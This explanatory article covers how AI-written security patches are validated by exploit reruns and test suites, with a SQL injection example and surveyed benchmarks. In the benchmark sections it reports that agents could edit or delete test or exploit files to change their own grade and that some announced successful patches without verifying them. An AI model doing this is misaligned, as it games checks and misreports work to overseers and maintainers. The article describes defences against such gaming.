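# Validating AI-Generated Security Patches by Exploit and by Test Suite

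## What is a security patch, and in what two ways can it be checked?

A security patch is a change to a program that closes a gap an attacker could use. Programmers used to write nearly all such patches, but by 2026 AI systems were writing them too. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet from the software company 1Password, describes AI-generated patches entering codebases everywhere, with long-term effects that nobody yet knows. There are two natural ways to check whether a patch works by running the program. One is to repeat the attack and see whether it fails. The other is to run the program's ordinary tests and see whether they still pass.

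The gap is called a vulnerability. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US standards institute's national database of such flaws, defines one as a weakness in code or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. This means an attacker can read what should be secret, change what should stay the same, or stop the program from serving anyone.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw in particular versions of a program, while a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of mistake. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, work with three flaws in Java projects that have separate CVE numbers but share the CWE number 835, for a loop that never reaches its exit. The type that matters most below is SQL injection, listed by MITRE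 as *CWE-89*. SQL is the language in which programs send instructions to databases, and an injection happens when text that a user typed becomes part of the instruction.

The number of CVEs is growing quickly. In the news report *Google*, Greig (2026) cites figures from the company's threat analysts showing 5,045 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. On open-source projects, the work of repairing these flaws often falls to a handful of maintainers. Kilian and Ingram (2026), writing from inside Google, discuss this work in *From Finding to Fixing*. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which tests open-source programs with generated inputs, has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. Each bug makes work for a maintainer, and Google now offers automated patches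 to reduce that work.

An AI coding agent, a language model with access to tools, usually writes automated patches. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands, and chooses its next step from the results. Whether a person or an agent writes it, a patch is what NIST's glossary describes as a "repair job", an immediate solution to a problem, though not necessarily the best one.

### Two demands and two checks

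A security patch must stop the attack and keep the program working. Meeting only one of these requirements is trivial, since deleting the vulnerable feature stops the attack and leaving the code unchanged keeps the program working.

People who work on patches word the demands slightly differently. Mierczuk and colleagues count a patch as successful if it closes every known route of attack and makes no erroneous change in the program's behaviour. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, asks for a full fix that leaves the program's functions intact and introduces no new vulnerability. This last requirement belongs with the demand about attacks, but it is harder to test because nobody has an exploit yet for a new flaw. The demands also conflict when organisations decide how soon to install a patch. NIST observed in August 2025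 that quick deployment shortens the period in which attackers can strike but raises the risk that a poorly tested patch disrupts operations.

Checking whether a patch stops the attack requires a proof-of-concept exploit (or "exploit" for short), which is an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability and so shows that it is real. The original exploit is the one that came with the vulnerability report. Exploit-based validation means accepting a patch only if an exploit that worked before the patch no longer works after it. The exploit must work before the patch because one that never worked will also fail against a useless patch.

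The check needs an oracle, which is anything that automatically decides whether the exploit worked. For memory-handling flaws, the oracle is often a sanitizer, a tool that programmers build into the program to make it stop and report an error as soon as it misuses memory. Other flaws need other oracles. Garg and Degiovanni use Java tests that run the vulnerable code and fail if, say, the program throws an exception or runs past a time limit. The same tests pass on the repaired version.

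The project's functional test suite, as it stood before the fix, checks whether the patched program still does its job. A typical test runs the program on an input and compares the result with one that a developer wrote in advance, so the oracle here is the developer's list of expected results. Test-based validation means accepting a patch if the program passes this suite.

Researchers can judge a patch without running anything. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed earlier research and found that some groups compared patches with the developers' fix by eye, while others scored the textual similarity of the two. Expert comparison is probably the most accurate method available, but it is slow. Similarity scores are quick but can mislead badly, since a patch may match the official fix almost word for word and still do nothing because one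 variable name is wrong. Most recent repair tools therefore rely on running the program, usually with both the exploit and the functional tests.

### A customer lookup and four edits

Suppose a company has an internal web page where staff type a customer's name to get that customer's record. The program pastes the typed name between two quotation marks in a database query. For a customer called Smith, the result is `SELECT record FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`, which works as intended. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security non-profit, uses a very similar lookup as its standard example of what to avoid.

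The apostrophe is the same character as the quotation mark. When a member of staff looks up Ms O'Brien, the database treats the name as ending after the O, cannot parse the remaining letters, and returns an error. An attacker can use the same flaw by typing text that closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true of every customer, which makes the database return the whole table. The root cause of both the error and the attack is that the program mixes typed text with instructions.

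The company's functional test suite has three tests. Smith's name must return Smith's record, Garcia's name must return Garcia's, and a made-up name must return "no such customer". None of the names contains an apostrophe. A test with O'Brien would have failed from the start and exposed the mistake. The original exploit is the exact text typed by the person who reported the flaw. A sanitizer would not work as its oracle, because the program never misuses memory. The oracle has to check whether the reply contains records that do not belong to the name typed.

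An AI coding agent might submit any of four edits:

- The tidy-up renames a variable and rewrites a comment. The program behaves exactly as before.
- The apostrophe rule refuses any name that contains an apostrophe.
- The exact-match rule refuses the attack text from the report, character for character, and lets everything else through.
- The parameterised query sends the database the instruction with a placeholder where the name should go, and then hands over the typed text separately. By the time the text arrives, the instruction is complete, so the database can only compare the text with the names it holds. If someone types the attack, OWASP explains, the database looks for a customer who really has that odd string as a name.

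The table shows how each edit does on the two checks and on two inputs that neither check includes. The first input is an exploit variant, which is a different input that reaches the same vulnerability. Here it is the same attack with another always-true condition. The second input is Ms O'Brien's name.

| Edit | Existing tests | Original exploit | Exploit variant | Ms O'Brien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
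| No edit | pass | works | works | database error |
| Tidy-up | pass | works | works | database error |
| Apostrophe rule | pass | stopped | stopped | refused |
| Exact-match rule | pass | stopped | works | database error |
| Parameterised query | pass | stopped | stopped | record found |

Only the parameterised query meets both demands. On their own, the existing tests accept all the patches, including a tidy-up that leaves the company as exposed as before. The suite passed on the vulnerable program, so none of its tests can depend on the vulnerability being fixed.

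Checking the edits with only the original exploit rules out the tidy-up but accepts the other three, two of which are wrong. Adding the tests doesn't change this result, because the two wrong edits, the apostrophe rule and the exact-match rule, pass both checks. The tests would help against a cruder edit, such as one that switched the lookup off, which would block every attack but fail any test that looked up Smith.

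The exact-match rule is a bad patch because an attacker can bypass it by changing a character or two. MITRE calls lists of forbidden inputs "riddled with loopholes" as a defence against SQL injection. Real programs tend to have more routes for an attack than this small lookup does.

It is less clear whether the apostrophe rule is wrong. It stops the attack because the typed text sits between quotation marks, and an attacker needs an apostrophe to get out of them. Ms O'Brien's record was already out of reach, so for her the rule only replaces a database error with a refusal. The rule is acceptable if a patch only has to leave the program no worse than before. But the page exists to find customers, and some customers have apostrophes in their names. MITRE discusses the same problem with the name O'Reilly. Stripping out the apostrophe may lower the risk of injection, but the program then records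 the wrong name. The rule would do no harm in a field for order numbers, and MITRE says that forbidding such characters altogether may be the safest course where feasible. Whether the rule is acceptable therefore depends on what the field is for. The exploit contains no information about that, and neither does this test suite, though another might.

Yu and colleagues describe a similar real case in PHP, a widely used language for websites. A function that builds a list of values between two endpoints crashed on certain mixtures of types. The developers corrected a faulty condition so that such calls reached the code for numbers and produced a list. An automated repair tool instead added a check that raised an error if either endpoint was not text. Like the apostrophe rule, this check rejected input that the developers wanted the function to handle. Both patches stopped the exploit and passed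 PHP's existing tests.

### Plausible, correct, and the two kinds of error

A patch is plausible if it passes the checks applied to it, whether or not it is correct. Plausibility therefore depends on which checks are used. The tidy-up is plausible to someone who runs only the existing tests, but not once they try the exploit. A correct patch meets both demands on every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. Only the parameterised query in the table is correct.

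False acceptance means passing a wrong patch. The existing tests falsely accept the tidy-up, and the two checks together falsely accept the apostrophe rule and the exact-match rule.

A false rejection occurs when a check fails a correct patch. The table has no example, but a small change to the test suite would produce one. Suppose a developer had noticed the error page that comes up for O'Brien, mistaken it for intended behaviour, and written a test that requires it. The parameterised query would fail that test because it correctly returns her record. An exploit check can also reject a correct patch. If its oracle passes a patch only when the response contains "input refused", it will fail the parameterised query, which returns "no such customer" when attacked.

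Percentages of false acceptance can have different denominators. The existing tests accept four edits, three of them wrong, so 75% of the accepted edits are wrong. There were only three wrong edits in total, so the tests also accept 100% of the wrong edits. Yu and colleagues report the first percentage, the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which depends on the patch writer as well as the check. An agent that always wrote parameterised queries would reduce it to zero even if the test suite stayed just as weak.

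How much should resistance to the original exploit count in judging the quality of code that an AI system has patched or written from scratch?

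## What can a functional test suite show about a security fix?

The test suite a project had before the fix shows almost nothing about whether the flaw is gone. The vulnerable program already passed it, so a patch that leaves the program's behavior unchanged, like the tidy-up of the customer lookup, passes too. Some projects tolerate a few failing tests, but this makes little difference because such a patch still gets the same score as the vulnerable program.

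A likelihood ratio puts a number on how weak this evidence is. It compares how often patches pass when they have closed the flaw with how often they pass when they haven't:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{flaw closed})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{flaw open})}$$

Passing the test suite multiplies the odds that the flaw is closed by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 makes those odds ten times higher and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

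In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 200 patches, of which 100 close the flaw and 100 leave it open. The existing test suite passes 95 of the patches that close the flaw and 90 of those that don't, so a patch that closes it is only about 1.06 times as likely to pass (0.95/0.90). A pass therefore raises the probability that a patch closes the flaw from 50% to 51% (95/185). All 100 patches that close the flaw also stop the original exploit, as do 30 of the others, by means such as the exact-match rule. A patch that closes the flaw is thus about 3.3 times as likely to stop the exploit (1/0.30), and seeing a patch stop it raises the probability from 50% to 77%.

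The suite's ratio can fall below 1, meaning that patches that close the flaw pass less often than patches that don't. Closing a flaw usually requires changing what the program does, which sometimes breaks tests, while a patch that hardly changes the program breaks none. Suppose 100 patches close the flaw and 100 don't, and the suite passes 90 of the first group and 98 of the second. A pass then lowers the probability that a patch closes the flaw from 50% to 48%, while a failure raises it to 83%, because 10 of the 12 failing patches close the flaw. Nobody should accept a patch because it fails its tests, but the example shows how poorly the suite measures security.

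In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) had three AI models patch 112 real flaws. For each model, between 94% and 98% of the patches passed the projects' existing tests.

A pass shows only that the behaviour covered by the tests has survived. Checking this matters most for patches that have already stopped the exploit, since removing a feature also stops attacks on it. In *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model DeepSeek-V3 produced 53 patches that stopped the exploit, and 12 of them broke functional tests.

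### When a test is also an attack

The argument so far applies to the suite as it stood before the fix. Developers who repair a flaw often add a test that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. For the customer lookup, such a test might submit the attack text from the report and check that the answer is "no such customer". It would be in the same file as the tests for Smith and Garcia and run with them, but it is the original exploit with an expected answer added, so the do-nothing patch fails it.

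Several well-known benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) depend on tests like this. SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from bug reports on Python projects, runs the developers' new tests on the agent's patch and requires certain tests to go from failing to passing. Vul4J, a collection of 79 Java vulnerabilities, takes its tests from the commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that fixed each flaw. VJBench, introduced in *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), adds 42 more Java vulnerabilities. It includes a vulnerability only if the fixing commit contained at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it.

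Wu and colleagues required each fixing commit to include a test, which excluded 314 of the 698 vulnerabilities whose fixes they had traced. A test for the flaw is useful, but none was available for at least 45% of those fixes.

Wei and colleagues apply the same before-and-after rule to tests from fixing commits, and they call a test that meets it a proof of concept. One group can therefore call a check a functional test while another calls it an exploit. The choice of term mostly depends on who wrote the check and where they stored it. The input the check runs and what it observes are more useful for judging a patch.

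A functional test usually runs an ordinary input and compares the output with an exact expected result. An exploit with a sanitizer as its oracle runs a hostile input but checks only whether the program misuses memory. A test from a fixing commit can combine the hostile input with an exact expected result. Yu and colleagues consider such a test more valuable than the exploit it was based on because it records what the developers expect the repaired program to do, which the exploit does not.

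A test's input determines whether it can detect the flaw. Any input that makes the vulnerable program visibly fail, such as a lookup of the name O'Brien, will expose a patch that does nothing, even if the input isn't an attack. Which bad repairs pass then depends on what result the test checks. If the O'Brien test checks only that the database reports no error, a patch that rejects apostrophes passes, because it refuses the name before any query runs. If the test requires O'Brien's record to be returned, only the parameterised query passes.

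### The repair tools of 2015

Researchers in automated program repair learned how much the observation matters by re-examining their field's best-known results. GenProg repaired C programs by a kind of artificial evolution. It made random edits, kept the variants that passed more tests, and recombined them until one passed every test. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects.

Qi, Long and colleagues reran GenProg's patches for 55 defects in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). For 37 of the defects, none of the reported patches produced the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used to build them. Some test scripts had ignored the output and checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means that it finished normally. Two other tools, RSRepair and AE, had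 the same problem.

| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a patch that passed the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | none before this study | 27 | 3 |

The drop from the second column to the third comes from not comparing outputs properly, which researchers can correct. The drop from the third to the fourth is harder to correct, because those patches gave the right output on every input in the suite.

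Most of the patches that passed the tests worked by deletion. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to removing functionality. To demonstrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. Kali did at least as well as GenProg and the two other more elaborate tools. Some of the deletions by those three tools removed safety checks, so patches for ordinary bugs introduced new buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

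For most of the defects, the unpatched program already passed every test but one. Test results therefore gave the search almost no guidance, and deleting the code that caused the failure was often the easiest way to pass them all. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. The stronger suite excluded the wrong patches without helping GenProg find correct ones.

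Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem under more controlled conditions in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year. They collected 998 faulty programs students had submitted for six small exercises in a first programming course. Each exercise had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the specification and one generated automatically to cover a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) built patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers graded the patches on the generated tests.

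Every patch had passed all the tests available to the tool, but the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, a term from machine learning for a solution that fits the examples used to build it but fails on others. Tools given more of the instructor's tests produced patches that did better on the held-out suite. The origin of the tests also mattered, since patches built on the automatically generated suite did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on the generated suite.

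In their experiments, when a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to repair them. This matters for security because a vulnerable program in wide use normally passes everything except the attack. The programs were exercises with model solutions of at most 24 lines, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to large projects. The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, about as badly as the tools did.

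Language models don't search for patches as GenProg did. A model takes the code and a description of the flaw as input, and it was trained on many other repairs. Yu and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that such tools fit their patches less closely to one project's tests. But the patches can still pass the tests without being correct. Wu and colleagues had Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, generate ten patches for each of 50 vulnerabilities from Vul4J and VJBench. Averaged over 25 runs, Codex produced a patch that passed all the tests for 15.5 vulnerabilities. The researchers read every passing patch and found a correct one for 10.2. About a third of the apparent repairs were therefore wrong, even though these benchmarks include tests that expose the flaw.

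That result needs qualifying because Codex is long obsolete and because Wu and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it behaved the same way as the developers' own. Under this strict standard, a sound repair with a different design can fail.

### What benchmarks accept as a fix

Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets that researchers use to evaluate AI-written patches. The table covers eight of them. All are collections of vulnerabilities except SWE-bench, whose tasks are mostly ordinary bugs. PatchAgent is primarily a repair tool, but it includes its own set of test cases.

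| Benchmark | Language | What must stop failing | Must existing tests also pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Python | developers' new tests | yes |
| VJBench | Java | test from the fixing commit | yes |
| Vul4J | Java | test from the fixing commit | yes |
| Vul4C | C/C++ | original exploit | yes |
| PatchAgent | C/C++ | original exploit | yes |
| ExtractFix | C/C++ | original exploit | no |
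| ARVO | C/C++ | original exploit | no |
| SEC-bench | C/C++ | original exploit | no |

The row for VJBench differs from the survey by Le and colleagues, which describes the benchmark as relying entirely on the project's existing tests. Wu and colleagues' admission rule guarantees a test that fails on the vulnerable version, so a patch that changes nothing cannot pass. Taken literally, the survey's description would make VJBench the only benchmark in the table that such a patch could pass. *LLMSecCode* (2024), an evaluation framework that reuses both Java collections, also describes their test cases as confirming each vulnerability. The survey probably describes VJBench this way because the attack is inside the test suite rather than in a separate exploit file.

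So none of the eight accepts a patch just because it passes the old suite. The same is true of researchers' repair tools. Yu and colleagues sorted 24 repair systems by how their creators had validated the patches. Thirteen ran the program. Five of those used only the exploit, and eight used both the exploit and the existing tests. None used the existing tests alone. Of the other 11 systems, eight relied on people comparing patches and three on similarity scores. Researchers therefore agree that something has to fail before the patch and stop failing after it, but they differ over what else to require.

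The last three rows of the table require nothing else, so a patch that disables the vulnerable feature can count as a success there. Also running the existing test suite rules out the crudest of these patches, if the suite covers the feature.

Using tests as an oracle also creates practical problems. PatchAgent, Vul4C, Vul4J and VJBench run the existing tests on the copy of the project that the patch writer has changed. Le and colleagues point out that an agent with access to the test files could alter or delete a test, deliberately or not, and so change its own grade. SWE-bench adds the developers' tests after the agent has finished, which can cause a correct patch to be marked as a failure. In a trial with Fiber, a Go web framework, an agent repaired the flaw correctly and then, as good practice demands, updated a test to cover it. The developers had changed the same test, and the evaluation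 software recorded a failure because it couldn't merge the two versions.

That was a false rejection caused entirely by bookkeeping. Le and colleagues report that such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run of their own dataset. To prevent the collisions, they restore the affected test files to their original state before adding the developers' tests.

### Judging a patch without running it

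Testing a patch by running the program requires a working copy of the program, often an old version with old libraries, and an exploit that still works. Setting these up can take a lot of effort. Wei and colleagues collected 1,000 vulnerabilities and allowed two hours for each attempt to build a running environment with an exploit. They succeeded for 230 and could only compare patches as text for the other 770.

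The simplest comparison is exact match, which accepts a patch only if it is identical to the reference patch, the fix that the benchmark treats as correct. BLEU-4 is a looser measure that counts how many runs of up to four symbols the two patches share. CodeBLEU also compares the code's syntax and how data moves through it.

All three measure how closely a patch resembles the official fix, but a security flaw can depend on a single character. Suppose a program keeps a list of ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and an attacker can read memory beyond the end by asking for a higher number. The official fix rejects any request where `position >= 10`. A candidate patch that used `position > 10` would score as nearly identical, but it would still let an attacker ask for entry 10, which lies outside the list. A correct patch that rewrote the function to loop over the ten valid entries and return the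 one that matches would score badly.

The reference patch can itself be a poor standard. Developers often put a security fix in the same commit as unrelated tidying or new features, so a patch that leaves those out gets a lower similarity score. Wei and colleagues had four security researchers cut the 1,000 official fixes down to the essential lines. Eight senior experts reviewed the result and found that 103 of the fixes needed correcting.

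A language model acting as judge can in principle do better, because it can identify differently worded patches that have the same effect. Wei and colleagues gave two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, the candidate patch, the official fix and a description of the vulnerability, and asked for a verdict with reasons. The verdicts matched the results of execution in 76% to 81% of cases, across patches by three models for the 230 vulnerabilities with running environments. Wei and colleagues conclude that a judge can be a practical, cheap substitute for execution where an approximate answer is enough.

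The agreement figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the patches failed. Depending on the model, only 43 to 52 of the 230 patches passed both the exploit and the functional tests, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with the execution results in 77% to 81% of cases.

The judges' acceptance of a patch was still evidence that it worked. The published counts imply that roughly half of the accepted patches worked when run and half failed, whereas only about a fifth of all the patches worked. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of between 3 and 4.

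One error involved a patch for Grafana, a program for displaying data, that replaced a hand-assembled database address with one built by a library. GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 (Wei and colleagues don't say which) read the patch and approved it, reasoning that this change prevents injection. But the program would not compile, because the patch called a component named `url` that was not defined in that file. The judges also rejected working patches because they looked unlike the official fix.

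Both judges date from 2025, and newer models would probably catch an undefined name, but their verdicts would still be predictions of what happens when the program runs. Where a working copy of the program and an exploit exist, running the exploit shows whether the patch works for that input. A judge is most useful for the 770 vulnerabilities without them, where its verdicts are also hard to check.

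## How is a patch tested against the original exploit, and what have such tests found?

Rerunning an exploit is a before-and-after comparison in which the patch should be the only thing that changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VulnRepairEval*, a benchmark of real flaws in Python projects, follow a typical procedure:

1. Find the official fix in the project's history and build the version from just before it.
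2. Run the exploit on that version and confirm that it works.
3. Apply the AI system's patch to a second copy of the same version.
4. Build the patched copy in an identical container, a sealed environment with its own fixed libraries and settings.
5. Run the same exploit on the patched copy.
6. Compare the results. The patch passes if the exploit worked before and fails now.

Building the old version can be the hardest part, because software stops building when the libraries it depends on change or disappear. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild vulnerable versions from the records of Google's OSS-Fuzz service, and 63% failed to build with existing tools. Their system reproduced 81% of the flaws they attempted. They published all 6,138 reproduced flaws as ready-made containers, which other researchers now use as test cases.

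Some groups also run the exploit on the officially fixed version before testing AI patches. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) keeps a case only if the exploit triggers the flaw before the official fix and fails after it. An exploit that still works after the official fix may depend on another bug, in which case even a sound patch would fail the test.

Where the program crashes also matters. *SyzHarness* (2026), a system for reproducing Linux kernel flaws, requires the crash to be consistent with the code that the fix changed, because the same input can trigger an unrelated bug. A tester who counted any crash might reject a correct patch if the program ran safely through the repaired code and crashed later.

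### What counts as the exploit working

For a memory error, the tester builds the unpatched and patched copies with a sanitizer and checks for its report, which gives the error's type and location in the code. Without a sanitizer, a program that reads past the end of an array may use whatever data is there and exit normally.

Other flaws produce no such report, so the tester looks for the attack's effect. If an attacker can make a program run commands, the exploit might make it create a file with a chosen name, and the tester checks whether the file exists. If the attack slows the program with a long text search, the tester measures the running time. Wang and colleagues run each exploit inside a wrapper that records its output, error messages, exit code and running time, then compare these with that exploit's expected result.

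The expected result has to be specific. A repaired Python function often raises an error when it refuses hostile input, but a vulnerable function may also raise one during a successful attack, so an error alone doesn't show whether the patch worked.

### Reproduced, blocked or inconclusive

A missing crash or file can have several causes, and a good patch is only one of them. Suppose an agent's patch for the customer lookup contains a syntax error and the page no longer loads. The attack returns no records, just as it would after a successful repair. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, therefore sort reruns into three outcomes: reproduced, blocked and inconclusive. For the customer lookup, they would look like this:

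| What happens when the tester reruns the attack | Other customers' records returned? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The page returns the whole table | yes | reproduced |
| The page answers "no such customer" | no | blocked |
| The page doesn't load | no | inconclusive |
| The attack script can't connect to the page | no | inconclusive |

A tester who looked only at the middle column would accept the last three rows as repairs. Sending an ordinary request in the same run helps to tell them apart, because if the page still returns Smith's record, it was working when it blocked the attack.

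An inconclusive run should not count as a pass, but the patch isn't always the cause. A patch that won't compile has failed, but a test that times out on an overloaded machine should be run again.

A flaw can be wrongly recorded as fixed for years. OSS-Fuzz periodically checks whether developers have repaired the flaws it found. Mei and colleagues compared its records with their own rebuilt versions and found more than 300 flaws that it had marked as fixed but that were still open.

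The patching agent can also produce a false "blocked" result by deleting or changing the exploit file. Iranmanesh and colleagues copy the exploit files before the agent starts and undo any changes it makes to the originals. Shi and colleagues lock the test files and scripts and run the final checks themselves. These independent checks are important because some of the agents they studied announced a successful patch without having verified it. For the current version of *CyberBench* (2026), a benchmark of finding and patching flaws, Vals AI reran its evaluations in offline environments with a hardened grader and kept only the 56 patching tasks it could grade reliably that way.

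### Flaws that trigger only sometimes

Some exploits work only when the timing is right. In a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, an attacker swaps a file or folder after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Naeem and Henry (2026), in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, study such a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. After runc checks a folder, the attacker replaces it with a link to the host computer's files, which exposes those files inside the container. The time between check and use is typically at most 28 millionths of a second, and the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary runs.

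A single run of the unpatched program would therefore look like a successful repair about 70% of the time. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a useless patch survives $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For the runc flaw, 13 runs bring this below 1%. An attack that works once in a thousand runs would need about 4,600 runs to reach the same level. Naeem and Henry cite measurements of another race with a success rate of about 7 in ten million on one system, which would require nearly seven million runs.

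Testers must also run the exploit the same number of times before and after the patch, as *SyzHarness* does. A tester who ran it a hundred times on the old version and once on the new one would see improvement where there was none.

Naeem and Henry avoid repetition by controlling the timing. Their tool, Chronos, pauses the program just before it uses the folder, waits for the attacker's swap to finish, and then resumes the program. With Chronos, the attack on the vulnerable runc succeeded in all 100 runs.

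Chronos also labels a version fixed only when it has positive evidence, such as the program using the folder it originally checked even after the swap has finished. Otherwise, the run is indeterminate. Two simpler checkers that looked only for the attack's effect labelled the vulnerable runc as fixed in 800 trials where the swap had not taken effect in time. Chronos did not make this mistake in any of those trials.

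### VulnRepairEval and its 23 flaws

In 2025, Wang and colleagues built their benchmark to judge patches by whether they stop a real exploit. They started with 448 CVEs in open-source projects and looked for public exploits through the 2,493 links in the CVEs' national vulnerability database entries. They used DeepSeek-V3 to identify the linked pages that contained complete, runnable exploits, which covered 109 CVEs. When they tried these exploits on the vulnerable projects, they found that the model had made only one wrong selection. They kept 23 CVEs of nine types that suited automated testing.

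The 23 cases are about 5% of the starting set, and flaws with working public exploits may not be typical of the rest. With so few cases, each success also changes a model's score by more than four percentage points.

The researchers gave 12 models the full source of the files that the official fix changed, but no description of the flaw. Each model had to either find the flaw and write a patch in a strict line-by-line format, or reply that the code needed no change. The models could not run anything.

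Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired the most flaws, five of 23 (22%). DeepSeek R1 repaired four, DeepSeek V3 repaired three, and four models repaired none. The average across all 12 models was about 7%. Of the 20 successful patches, 13 were for three flaws that came from loading data in the YAML format in a way that let the data run code. At least one of those three could be fixed just by replacing a risky function. Fifteen of the 23 flaws were not repaired by any model.

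Wang and colleagues classified 138 attempts by six models that reason at length before answering. Fourteen attempts worked. In 92, the majority, the model missed the vulnerable code, and in the other 32 it found the code but wrote a patch that wouldn't apply or didn't stop the exploit. DeepSeek V3, which wasn't among the six, submitted patches for only three of the 23 flaws, and all three stopped their exploits.

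So the low scores mostly show that the models of 2025 were bad at finding flaws by reading code when no specific flaw had been pointed out to them. Agents given a specific flaw to patch were already doing much better. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), published four months earlier, reports patching scores of 90% for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 87.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code on 40 flaws for which companies or projects had paid rewards.

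Wang and colleagues present their work as correcting the misconception that "passing tests implies a fix". The tidy-up of the customer lookup shows that this belief is wrong, but their experiment doesn't measure how often patches pass the tests without stopping the exploit. In VulnRepairEval, a patch succeeds if it applies to the project and the exploit then fails. The researchers ran no functional test suites. Some of the patches that missed the flaw would probably have passed such tests, but counting them would require running both checks on the same patches.

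Without functional tests, a patch that disabled all YAML loading would count as a repair, and the same could happen in the other exploit-only benchmarks. A patch that stopped the program from starting might also count, because the success rule doesn't allow for an inconclusive result.

Wang and colleagues accept that the exploit's failure is "necessary, not sufficient", and they report rerunning attacks with varied inputs to reduce the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's five successes, for example, include a patch for joblib, a Python library that passed a text setting to `eval`, which runs text as code. The official fix allows only simple arithmetic in the setting, while Gemini's patch screens the text for suspicious patterns and then still passes it to `eval`. Wang and colleagues consider Gemini's patch weaker, but it counts as a success because it stopped the exploit.

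The same problem affects the study's highest score. DeepSeek V3 went from three repairs to six when the researchers let models explore the code and revise their work through a program called SWE-agent. It tended to add filters for hostile input, which Wang and colleagues say may leave the root cause in place, much as the exact-match rule did in the customer lookup.

### When the agent chooses the flaw

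CyberGym-E2E, from June 2026, includes the functional tests that VulnRepairEval left out. It also has a harder setting in which the agent receives no exploit. Shi and colleagues collected 920 memory errors from 139 open-source projects, mostly in C and C++, with a median size of about 1,800 files. In the harder setting, the agent has to find a flaw, write an exploit for it and patch it. The researchers then check four things in order:

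1. The agent's exploit crashes the unpatched program.
2. It no longer does so after the patch.
3. The patched program passes the developers' functional tests.
4. The patch also stops the benchmark's own exploit, which the agent has never seen.

An attempt succeeds if it passes the first three checks; the fourth is only for diagnosis. In an easier setting, the agent receives the benchmark's exploit and the crash report and just has to write the patch.

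The table gives success rates as percentages of all tasks. The first three models worked on an initial set of 615 tasks and the later ones on all 920. Each attempt had a $10 limit, except in the last row.

| Model | Patching only, exploit supplied | Own exploit works | Patch stops it | Tests also pass | Benchmark's exploit also stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
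| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5 | 30.2 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6 | 29.6 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8 | 66.3 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 26.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.3% of the tasks when it had the exploit, but only 19.2% when it had to find a flaw itself. Finding flaws was clearly harder, but the cost limit also lowered the second score. More than half of its runs ended at the limit, and without that limit it solved 34.1%.

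Among patches that stopped the agent's exploit, about 12% of those by Opus 4.5 and less than 1% of those by GPT-5.4 failed the functional tests.

The last column is the hardest to interpret. It shows that only about 40% of Opus 4.5's successful patches also stopped the benchmark's exploit. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to agents finding different flaws from the one the benchmark had recorded, and they count these patches as valid. A large project often contains several flaws, and the agents weren't told which one to look for.

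That seems right for an agent sent to search for unknown flaws. Its exploit shows that the flaw was real before the patch, so it serves the same purpose as the original exploit for a reported flaw. For a maintainer who has received a report, however, a patch has failed if the reported attack still works, even if the patch fixed something else.

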